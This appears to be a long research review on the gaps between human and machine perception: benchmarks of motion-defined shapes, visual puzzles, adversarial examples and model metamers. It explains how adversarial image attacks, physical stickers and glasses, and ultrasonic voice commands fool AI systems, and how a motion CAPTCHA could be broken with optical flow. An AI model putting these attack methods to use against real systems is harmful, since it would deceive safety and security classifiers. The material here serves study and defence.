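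Liu and colleagues used the same effect to block ultrasonic commands. The phone's own speaker continuously plays a weak signal that people can't hear. If an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone's non-linearity mixes the two signals, which garbles the command. Otherwise, the protective signal stays above the frequency range that the recogniser uses. The defence blocked over 98% of attempts for each of three kinds of attack at a distance of 50 centimetres, and ordinary voice commands still worked. But because the owner can't hear whether the protection is on, they have to trust the phone's software, measure the signal with a suitable microphone, or test the phone with a harmless ultrasonic command.

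Radio sensing is similarly hard for a person to check. VocalPrint, a system from 2020, uses millimetre-wave radar to detect vibrations in the throat and confirm that a command comes from a live person. Ning and colleagues credit it with stopping more than 90% of attacks. A supervisor can't see the radio waves, and a display of the radar signal would mean little without training. They can still test the system on cases to which they know the answer, such as a person speaking and a loudspeaker playing a recording of the same words, and count its mistakes. But this test covers only the kinds of deception that someone has thought to include. A designer who tested a voice assistant in 2016 with every audible trick available, for example, would still have missed ultrasound.

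## Visual tests that people pass and models fail

A moth resting on bark can be almost impossible to find until it moves. Its colours don't change, but its speckles now move together against the still bark, which makes its outline obvious. Psychologists call this grouping by common fate. A shape that is visible only because it moves differently from its surroundings is called a motion-defined shape. People recognise such shapes easily, but vision-language models have done very badly on them, even though the video file contains all the information a person needs. This differs from the ultrasound example, in which the machine's sensor detected a signal that people could not hear.

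### How SpookyBench hides a shape

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every single frame looks like random black and white specks. Of these, 210 hide words, 184 hide objects and 57 hide moving scenes. For a word or an object, the program works as follows:

1. It draws the shape as a mask *M*, which is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it.
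2. It fills two sheets with random specks, one for the shape and one for the background.
3. In frame *t*, each pixel (*x*, *y*) inside the shape copies the first sheet at (*x*, *y* + *vt*), where *v* is the speed. Each pixel outside copies the second sheet at (*x*, *y* − *vt*). The sheets wrap around at the edges.

As *t* grows, the specks inside the letter move up and those outside move down. With *v* at 2 pixels a frame, a white speck at row 100 moves to row 98 in the next frame if it is inside the letter, and to row 102 if it is outside. A paused frame gives no useful sign of where the letter ends, because both regions are equally random, so a program has to compare frames to find the boundary.

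For the moving scenes, the researchers instead took real footage, such as a person walking, and estimated the distance to each point. Specks slide wherever that distance falls within a chosen range and stay still everywhere else.

### People and models on SpookyBench

Upadhyay and colleagues had six people watch all the videos and type what they saw. They also tested 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model scored 0%. They then showed two of the models frames with the boundaries between differently moving regions drawn on them.

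| Hidden content | People | All models | Qwen2-VL-7B, boundaries drawn | GPT-4o, boundaries drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 98.9% | 0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Objects | 98.2% | 0% | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| Moving scenes | 94.3% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Overall | 98.0% | 0% | 51.5% | 59.1% |

The wrong answers were far from the correct ones. Qwen models tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. One model listed times in seconds, and another described photographs of a cat and a building. The models also scored 0% in a second round of marking, in which GPT-4o accepted synonyms and partial matches.

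Upadhyay and colleagues then tested whether the models failed because they received too few frames. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different frame rates. They identified 95.6% at 30 frames a second, 95.0% at 20, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and none at 1. The drop makes sense because the specks look alike, so after a large jump nobody can tell which speck went where. Four models scored 0% at every rate, and the researchers conclude that frame rate does not explain the gap between people and models.

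That conclusion may be too strong for some of the models. Many systems sample a video's frames again, so a model given a video saved at 30 frames a second may process fewer. If the researchers left Gemini's default of one frame per second unchanged, the three Gemini models in the main test attempted a task at which people also score 0%.

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two vision-language models on up to 1,100 SpookyBench-style videos, but both still scored 0% on new ones. Two other vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, only had to detect whether a video contained any hidden shape, and they did little better than chance.

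Upadhyay and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks' architecture cannot extract the motion. But the two networks also did poorly on the videos they had trained on. V-JEPA 2 classified only 52.3% of its 100 training videos correctly, although large networks can usually memorise a hundred examples, even meaningless ones. So the training procedure or the preparation of the videos may have caused the failure. If the researchers made the 256 × 256 pixel clips by shrinking the original 960 × 540 frames, specks one to three pixels wide would largely have blurred into grey.

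The test with drawn boundaries is more informative. The researchers found the boundaries with a classical optical-flow algorithm, which estimates the distance and direction each part of a picture moves between two frames. Once this algorithm had turned motion into lines, the models could name more than half of the words and most of the objects. An ordinary digital computer can therefore extract the information, so the failure does not come from silicon. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, in which a computer model of motion processing in the visual cortex matched people at picking out shapes in moving dots, while 40 deep-learning systems for optical flow failed.

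Drawing the boundaries hardly helped with the moving scenes, where Qwen2-VL-7B identified one of 57 videos and GPT-4o identified two. This particular algorithm broke the boundaries into fragments because a walking person's limbs move in different directions. The background specks in these videos stay still, so subtracting each frame from the next, roughly as an event camera does, would leave most of the background blank and might have shown the figure more clearly.

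Six people are a small sample, but their overall scores were all within a few points of each other. The inconsistencies in *Time Blindness* are more worrying. It gives people's accuracy on objects as 92% in one place and 98.2% in another, and the number of models as 15 in the text but 29 in the table. It also describes a noise threshold above which detection of words jumps to 85.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0% for every model. The results with drawn boundaries are consistent with a set of 156 objects, not 184, but this matters little, since the models would still have scored about 48% and 55% overall if they had failed on all 28 missing objects.

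### A CAPTCHA made of moving dots

Websites use CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one from motion-defined shapes and tested it on AI agents, models that operate a web browser by themselves. Their benchmark, MVCAP-Bench, has 600 three-second looping videos, each with six possible answers, so guessing is right 16.7% of the time.

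A third of the items hide four-character strings in dots that drift against the background, and another third hide rotating objects. The rest are point-light displays of human actions, in which a few dots mark the moving body among other drifting dots. Thirty people answered samples of 60 items and got 99.6% right. A comparison version omits the background dots but keeps the same questions, answers and web page.

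| Hidden content | People | Best agent | Best agent, no background dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Rotating object | 100% | 20.0% | 75.5% |
| Human action | 98.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models through a program called Browser Use, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 16.8% overall. They also tested three models with their developers' own computer controls, and GPT-5.4 then answered 125 questions correctly, or 20.8%. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 9, so GPT-5.4 probably did slightly better than chance, even allowing for this being the best of 13 results. Seven of the ten models in Browser Use scored exactly 13.5% on text, which could happen if they all chose the same answer position whenever they couldn't interpret the video.

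Removing the background dots raised GPT-5.4's score in Browser Use from 16.8% to 61.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68.0%. The agents could therefore understand the question and click on an answer. With text, they struggled almost entirely with separating the letters from the background. With human actions, they mostly failed even when nothing hid the figure. People can see a person walking in a dozen or so moving dots, but the models seem unable to.

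The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because people watched the video while the agents worked from screenshots. A screenshot captures one frame, and the designers made sure that one frame reveals almost nothing. A person who saw only occasional screenshots would probably have to guess too.

Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a test that bypasses the browser and gives each model 10 frames from every second of video, or 30 in total. The models' averages rose only to between 17.0% and 20.9%, so the screenshots cannot be the whole explanation. However, 10 frames a second is a third of the full rate, and at that rate people identified only 35.8% of the words in SpookyBench. SpookyBench uses different videos, so people might do better or worse on the ones in this test. A fair comparison would give the models all 90 frames or show people the same 30.

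The result is also little evidence of how secure such a CAPTCHA would be, because an attacker doesn't have to rely on a model that looks at screenshots. A program could record the video, run an optical-flow algorithm and pass the resulting outlines to a model, much as the SpookyBench researchers did. Zhang and colleagues say they are measuring a gap in current agents and do not claim that machines will never solve the task.

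### Puzzles for young children

Models also fail on still pictures, where the frame rate cannot be the reason. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles based on books and visual tests for children under 12. The tasks include following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern, and require very little language or general knowledge. Sixteen adults scored 94.1% on average. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

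Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 puzzles are too few for a precise comparison.

One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin. Gemini described the cup's line as curving down and running around the outside of the maze, but switched to another line at a crossing and chose the wrong bin. Chen and colleagues see this as an example of a "verbalization bottleneck". On their account, models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, which preserves content like "a red car on a road" but loses whatever words cannot express, such as the exact curve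 of an edge.

A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was trained on 1,400 similar puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and tends to encourage longer written reasoning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for tracking lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This is some evidence that longer written reasoning does not help with tasks that are hard to put into words. The pattern is not very clean, though. Within the tracking puzzles, the model improved on metro maps, and it got much worse at rotation patterns, which should be easier to describe.

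To test whether language was the main obstacle, the researchers had three image generators draw their answers by tracing the path or circling the solution on the picture. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3% of 280 puzzles, and none of the three solved a maze. Chen and colleagues caution that these scores are not directly comparable with the others, and image generators may be worse at reasoning in general. Even so, the result gives little support to the theory that language is the main obstacle.

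Taken literally, the theory also does not match how common vision-language models work. Lan, Walter and colleagues explain in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) that such a model converts the picture's tokens into the same format as its word tokens and processes them together. The picture is therefore still available as lists of numbers while the model writes. Detail can be lost without any translation into words. In the open models they examined, they found that the tokens for different parts of a picture become more alike in deeper layers, which could make fine differences harder to use.

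### Newer models on human-easy questions

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 2,876 questions about still pictures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 37.2%.

Models have become much better at tracing lines. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, and Qwen-3.8-Max solved 80%. The older Qwen3-VL-235B, which had scored 16.9% on BabyVision's tracking puzzles, solved 32%. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 25 questions, but they make it unlikely that line tracing is beyond models of this general kind. Counting remains much harder, with a best score of 27.5%. In one picture, people counted 106 rings of one colour, while four models gave answers from 16 to 171.

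Some mistakes seem to come from expectation. A comic-strip bubble contained the meaningless word "cirto", and all four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. A cartoon fox's head faced forwards but its eyes were turned to the left. When asked which way it was looking, all four models answered every time that it was looking at the viewer.

A question counts as solved if any of three attempts is correct, which raises the models' scores. A model with a one-in-three chance of being right on each independent attempt would score 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Real attempts are not independent, but GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% still does not measure the chance that its first answer is right.

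In other respects the benchmark favours people. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three annotators had all answered it correctly, and they removed questions that models found too easy, which guarantees a gap between people and models. The benchmark also has no separately measured human score to compare with the models' 65.6%, and people could zoom in on the original pictures, while some models received resized ones. HumanSightBench is therefore better for identifying tasks that models struggle with than for estimating how often they make mistakes in everyday use.

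### Failing to see or failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture does not prove that the model failed to see something. It may have recognised the object without knowing the fact in question, misunderstood the question, or given the answer in the wrong form. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, developed a way to separate some of these causes. They used questions such as where an insect in a photograph comes from, and dropped any that a model could answer with the picture replaced by a blank canvas. They then tested four open models in steps:

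1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct thing, by name, and also tried three wrong names of the same general type. A model had recognised it only if it said yes to the right name and no to the others.
2. If the model had recognised it but answered the original question incorrectly, they asked again with the name in the question.
3. If the model now answered correctly, it knew the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. If it was still wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

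One model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed it on the East Coast of North America, although the species is native to Europe and Asia. On questions about plants and animals, models recognised the species but did not give the correct fact about it in 51% to 64% of all cases, and failed to recognise the species in 6% to 26%. On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, they recognised the subject but did not give the correct fact in about 37% of cases, and failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23%.

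The method probably overstates recognition somewhat. A model may accept "pale tussock moth" and reject three randomly chosen insects because it detects a pale, furry moth, without recognizing the species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the check with too coarse an identification. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a low score on factual questions about pictures as evidence of poor vision.

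This objection is much weaker against the tests with moving shapes. They require no specialist knowledge, and both include a comparison in which the question stays the same while the shape becomes easier to see. The agents read 100% of the strings without background dots and about 20% with them, a difference that lack of knowledge cannot explain. It is less clear whether lack of knowledge explains failures on the point-light figures, since a model may register every dot without having learned that the dots represent a body. Neither BabyVision nor HumanSightBench includes a comparison that changes only how easy the shapes are to see, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that errors on HumanSightBench may come from reasoning, misread questions or the automatic marking.

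High scores can also mislead. Lan and colleagues examined POPE, a widely used test with questions about whether a picture contains a particular object. Randomly deleting 75% of the picture's tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. The deleted tokens had already exchanged information with the rest, so the deletion removed less than three quarters of the picture's content. But the researchers got similar results when they changed the pictures themselves, using an image generator to replace the object in the question, such as a baseball glove, with something unrelated. Models still answered that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because the surrounding scene made it likely enough.

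A model's answer can also stay the same while its evidence weakens. Lan and colleagues measured this with

Δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If *p*(yes) falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and *p*(no) rises from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ falls from 2.2 to 0.4, but the model still answers yes and its accuracy does not change. In their tests, hiding the object lowered Δ, but usually left it well above the level for no picture at all.

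The models also rarely indicated that they could not see. When Lan and colleagues removed the picture and offered "unknown" as an answer, six of seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. The same tendency to answer anyway may be why Qwen models reported clocks and coffee cups in SpookyBench's noise.

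## Images that networks and people classify differently

People and networks can classify a picture differently even when neither has any trouble classifying it. In the best-known case, which Buckner (2020) describes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People noticed no difference, but an image classifier that had recognised the panda now labelled the picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

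Researchers can build a picture that looks like random coloured dots to people but produces the same activity in a network as a photograph of a bear. They call such a picture a model metamer. It is the opposite of an adversarial example, where a network responds to a difference that people ignore.

### How small changes add up

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe the standard method of attacking an image classifier. A program calculates how each colour value in a picture affects a trained network's answer, then nudges the values in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. A limit, written ε, keeps every value close to its original, for example within 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon", while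 an untargeted attack is meant only to make the right answer less likely.

A simple linear model helps explain why such small changes can work. Suppose the model computes

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a colour value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each *w* is a weight. A picture 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Say the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker moves every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, going up where the weight is negative and down where it is positive. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

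150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda rather than a gibbon, a shift of 5.9 moves the model's output from a 95% probability of a panda to a 95% probability of a gibbon. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary camera noise doesn't have this effect. If all the weights were the same size, the typical shift from random changes would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller.

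Real networks are not linear, and Buckner recounts that researchers first blamed their nonlinear parts. They later concluded that networks still respond too linearly to unusual pictures, so small changes accumulate through the layers. This explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why the same altered picture often fools other networks with different designs and separate training, sometimes into the same wrong answer.

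Attackers can also fool a network by changing what is in front of the camera, without editing an image file. Buckner describes stickers that made a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face-recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People can see the stickers and the glasses, but they don't treat them as evidence of what the sign is or who the man is.

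### Patterns that carry real information

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Training rewards accuracy, and a faint pattern that predicts "cat" can improve accuracy as much as ears or a tail can. Many researchers had instead attributed adversarial examples to networks memorising noise in their training pictures.

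Their definitions treat a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each picture *x*. With two categories, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

where E is the average over ordinary pictures. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ* to every picture:

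E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails the second test.

A feature can be non-robust and still be the better predictor. Suppose dogs and cats differ in two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in dogs and −1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow a bell curve, the sign of the first measurement identifies 84% of the animals correctly, and the sign of the second identifies 98%. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average in dogs divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second measurement by 0.2, the score drops to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier labels the dog a cat. Lowering the first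 measurement by 0.2 only reduces the score to 4.8.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, a classifier is vulnerable because people's idea of a small change does not match the way the data vary.

They then tested the theory on real photographs:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a new label, say "cat".
2. They altered the picture very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. People still saw a dog.
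3. They saved the altered picture with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. Either training set would look mislabeled to a person. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs.

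| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for the fixed rule are lower but more convincing. With random labels, the alterations might have made a dog look very slightly like a cat in ways that people could also recognise, and the new network could have learned from that. The fixed rule pairs the visible features of each class with the same wrong label, so a network that had learned from them would consistently misclassify real dogs and score below chance. The new network scored above chance, so it must have learned the imperceptible patterns, and these must also occur in ordinary photographs.

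The theory also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these pictures, as expected if those designs and the original network had learned the same patterns.

### Real features, artefacts or bugs

Buckner accepts that the patterns are not just noise, but he argues that a useful pattern may be an artefact rather than a property of the object in the picture. A lens flare, for instance, helps to locate the light source in a photograph, but it comes from light interacting with the lens. The patterns that networks use could similarly come from the way networks process pictures.

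Buckner leaves open whether the features that networks detect and people miss are artefacts. Many animals have a type of colour receptor that people lack, and a bird with one may see striking markings on plumage that looks plain to people. Those markings are real, even though people need instruments to detect them. Buckner suggests that researchers could tell real features from artefacts by checking whether very different training methods find the same feature, or whether changing the feature has the expected effects in the world.

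In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test much like the first. They used networks trained on labelled pictures to build one set of images from robust features and another from non-robust features. They then trained new networks on these images with three methods that don't use labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures.

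On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.79 with the robust features and 0.31 with the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained in the same way, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

This weakens the comparison with the bird, whose extra receptor would be useful for many purposes, but the patterns can still carry information about the category. Representing a pattern that barely changes the pixel values does little to help a network fill in missing patches, however well that pattern predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs contain this information, and Li and colleagues showed that some training methods make little use of it.

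Crawford and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. Some attacks, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit an accidental weakness in one network rather than a pattern in the data. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. These should have learned the same patterns from the data, so an attack that uses such a pattern should also affect their combined answer. If only the attacked network changes its answer, the cause is probably a bug.

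The measure is 0 when the other networks' answer does not change, and about 1 when it changes as much as it would between ordinary pictures of the two categories. In the table, a score below 0.1, the loosest of the three cut-offs, counts as a bug.

| Largest change to a colour value | Network's accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
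| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

So the weakest successful attacks rely mostly on bugs, and stronger ones almost entirely on patterns from the data. Two more tests support this distinction. When the researchers built attacks to fool one network but not the others, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original answer in about 86% of cases, while 95% of ordinary attacks survived the same changes. The researchers also repeated the relabelling experiment with pictures that fooled only one network. Networks trained on these pictures scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, which is about chance. The 2019 result therefore depends on the attacks that use patterns from the data.

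Bugs and easily manipulated features need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, reduced the share of bugs at an image change of 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest image change that could manipulate the network's features stayed at about 3/255. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples with their original labels in the training data, raised that figure to about 13/255.

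The boundary between the two kinds is blurry, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge. If a network learned a genuine pattern that the other four had missed, an attack using that pattern would count as a bug. The experiments also used small pictures and two convolutional designs, so the proportions may be quite different in large vision-language models.

### How people respond to the same changes

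In Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), people tried to guess how a network had classified images. The first experiment used 48 "fooling images", meaningless-looking patterns that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects. For example, it had labelled a golden blob a bagel. Each of 200 people saw every image with two labels, AlexNet's and a random one from the other images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People would score about 74% if they knew the answer for about half of the images and guessed the rest.

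People also did fairly well in harder versions of the task. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, 91% of people still chose the network's top label more often than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. Zhou and Firestone also showed people 100 handwritten digits altered to fool a network, and asked which wrong digit the network had classified each one as. For 73% of the digits, people picked the network's answer more often than chance.

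A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. People can guess that an orange-yellow blob is more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel, whatever the network based its answer on. Agreement also depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose, and it fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for such factors. People can therefore sometimes predict a network's mistake, but this is weak evidence that they use the same features as the network.

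Researchers have also tested whether the alterations influence people directly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw altered pictures very briefly. When they had to choose between two wrong answers, they tended to choose the one the attack had targeted. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the drop in people's accuracy at about 10%, with pictures shown for 60 to 70 milliseconds.

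Veerabadran and colleagues ran larger and better-controlled experiments. In the first, 38 people briefly saw pictures whose pixel values had been changed by up to 32 steps out of 255, and chose between the true category and the one the attack targeted. For comparison, they saw pictures with the same pattern added upside down, which has almost no effect on networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the pattern the right way up, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.66). However, 32 steps is a large change, and some of the effect may have come from the pattern covering useful parts of the picture.

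Their other experiments used changes of 2 to 16 steps and gave people unlimited time. Nearly 400 people took part in each. They saw two versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the original showed something else. In one experiment, the program had altered one version so that a network would rate it as more like a cat, and had added a mirror image of the same pattern to the other. People chose the version that the network scored higher for the named category more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

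The kind of image change that reverses a network's answer has a small but reliable effect on people. It shifts their choices from an even split to roughly 55 to 45, and only when the picture's obvious content can't settle the question. So people register at least some of the patterns these changes add, but give them very little weight. Their eyes are probably not the main obstacle to using these patterns. Training people with feedback might show whether they could learn to use them better.

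Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a network relies partly on patterns people can't interpret, an explanation in terms of ears and tails leaves out part of what determined the answer, and a complete explanation would make little sense to people. The same difficulty arises when networks find information in medical images that doctors cannot see.

### Building a model metamer

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences explains. Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. Their procedure works as follows:

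1. They feed a photograph into a trained network and record the activity at one stage, usually a layer or a block of layers.
2. They feed in random noise and measure how much its activity at that stage differs from the photograph's.
3. They adjust the noise slightly to reduce the difference, without changing the network's weights, and repeat this until the two nearly match.

A metamer qualified only if the network put it in the same category as the original input and responded to the two much more similarly than to random pairs of training examples. Information in these networks flows only forwards, so inputs that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

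Groups of about 20 people then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages usually looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and their accuracy for the last stages was close to chance. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the first set of tests, including five trained on larger collections of pictures. The networks still classified their own metamers as well as they classified photographs.

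The same happened with sound. Two networks had learned to recognise the word in the middle of a short recording, and people had to pick that word from a list of 793. Metamers from the networks' late stages sounded like noise.

Depth matters because each stage can discard information but cannot recover what an earlier stage has discarded. For instance, a stage that outputs only the sum of two numbers gives 8 for 3 and 5, but also for 100 and −92. If the next stage outputs only whether the sum is above 5, many more pairs become equivalent. A network must discard some information to recognize objects, since it has to respond the same way to a bear in sun and in shade. But these networks also respond the same way to a bear and a patch of noise.

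Feather and colleagues required each metamer only to look like the same kind of object as the photograph, not identical to it. Requiring an identical appearance would have been unfair, because a person can use many kinds of information to tell two pictures apart, while most of these networks had learned a single task. Passing the test proves little, since a network that simply copied its input would pass, but a network that fails cannot be a full account of how people recognise objects.

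Ilyas and colleagues had used almost the same procedure in 2019, but they started with an unrelated photograph. They altered it to make an ordinary network's activity match its activity for a target picture, yet the result still looked more like the starting photograph. Such an image combines both kinds of disagreement. The network responds to it as it does to the target picture, even though the two look quite different to people, and the changes that produce this response are ones people barely notice.

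### Why other networks fail on metamers

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Neither people nor the other networks could generally recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard network. Across many networks and stages, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Each network therefore seems to have invariances of its own, beyond those the task requires.

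A likely reason is that training controls a network's responses only to the kinds of input that occur in training. Networks that learn to recognise bears all have to ignore lighting and position. But ordinary training doesn't determine which patterns of noise produce the same activity as a bear, so this can depend on a network's design and its random starting weights.

Networks trained in the same way tend to share the non-robust features that make them vulnerable to adversarial examples, so one picture can fool many of them. The invariances that produce unrecognisable metamers, however, are mostly specific to a single network.

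*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its experiments confirm that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But when the researchers matched the activity of several convolutional networks at once, even the late-stage metamers looked natural and were recognisable. An image that matches several networks cannot depend on the peculiarities of one, so this suggests that the invariances networks share are closer to human ones. However, the experiments measured recognisability by comparing the classifications of the original and the metamer, not through a large test with people.

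People might also have individual invariances of this kind, but nobody can check with the same method, because it requires access to all of a system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are at least avoidable, since some changes to the networks greatly reduced them. *MAME* uses feedback from human observers to guide the search for metamers, which could let researchers study human invariances without access to the brain's internal activity.

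### Training and front ends that narrow the gaps

In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94.1% to 87.8%, as one would expect if the network had stopped using some useful but fragile features. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training also made metamers much easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images.

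They compared it with several other changes:

| Change to the network | Resistance to adversarial examples | Human recognition of metamers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Much better | Better, including at late stages |
| Training with random changes of the same size | Much less improvement | No similar benefit |
| First stage modelled on the primary visual cortex | Better | Worse than with anti-aliasing |
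| Anti-aliasing | About the same as with the cortex-like stage | Much better at middle stages, little better at the last |

Anti-aliasing blurs the signal slightly before the network reduces its resolution, so that fine detail doesn't turn into false coarse patterns. Neither this nor the first stage modelled on the visual cortex made late-stage metamers as easy to recognise as photographs. The speech networks began with a model of the inner ear, an even more direct imitation of biology, but their late-stage metamers were also harder to recognise than real speech. However, adversarial training worked better for these networks when it altered the output of the ear model instead of the original sound.

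The table also shows that resistance to attack does not guarantee recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, resistance and recognisability were correlated (*ρ* = 0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Standard measures of how well a network predicts brain activity also did not reliably identify the networks with more recognisable metamers. Jenelle Feather told MIT that adversarial training has a big effect, "but we don't really know why it has that effect".

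Changing the training pictures has helped less. Networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training networks on "stylized" photographs, which have altered textures, makes them rely more on shape, but Feather and colleagues found that it did not make the networks' metamers any more recognisable to people. Such training may still matter for adversarial examples, because Veerabadran and colleagues found that a network's reliance on shape was important for how well its adversarial examples influenced people.

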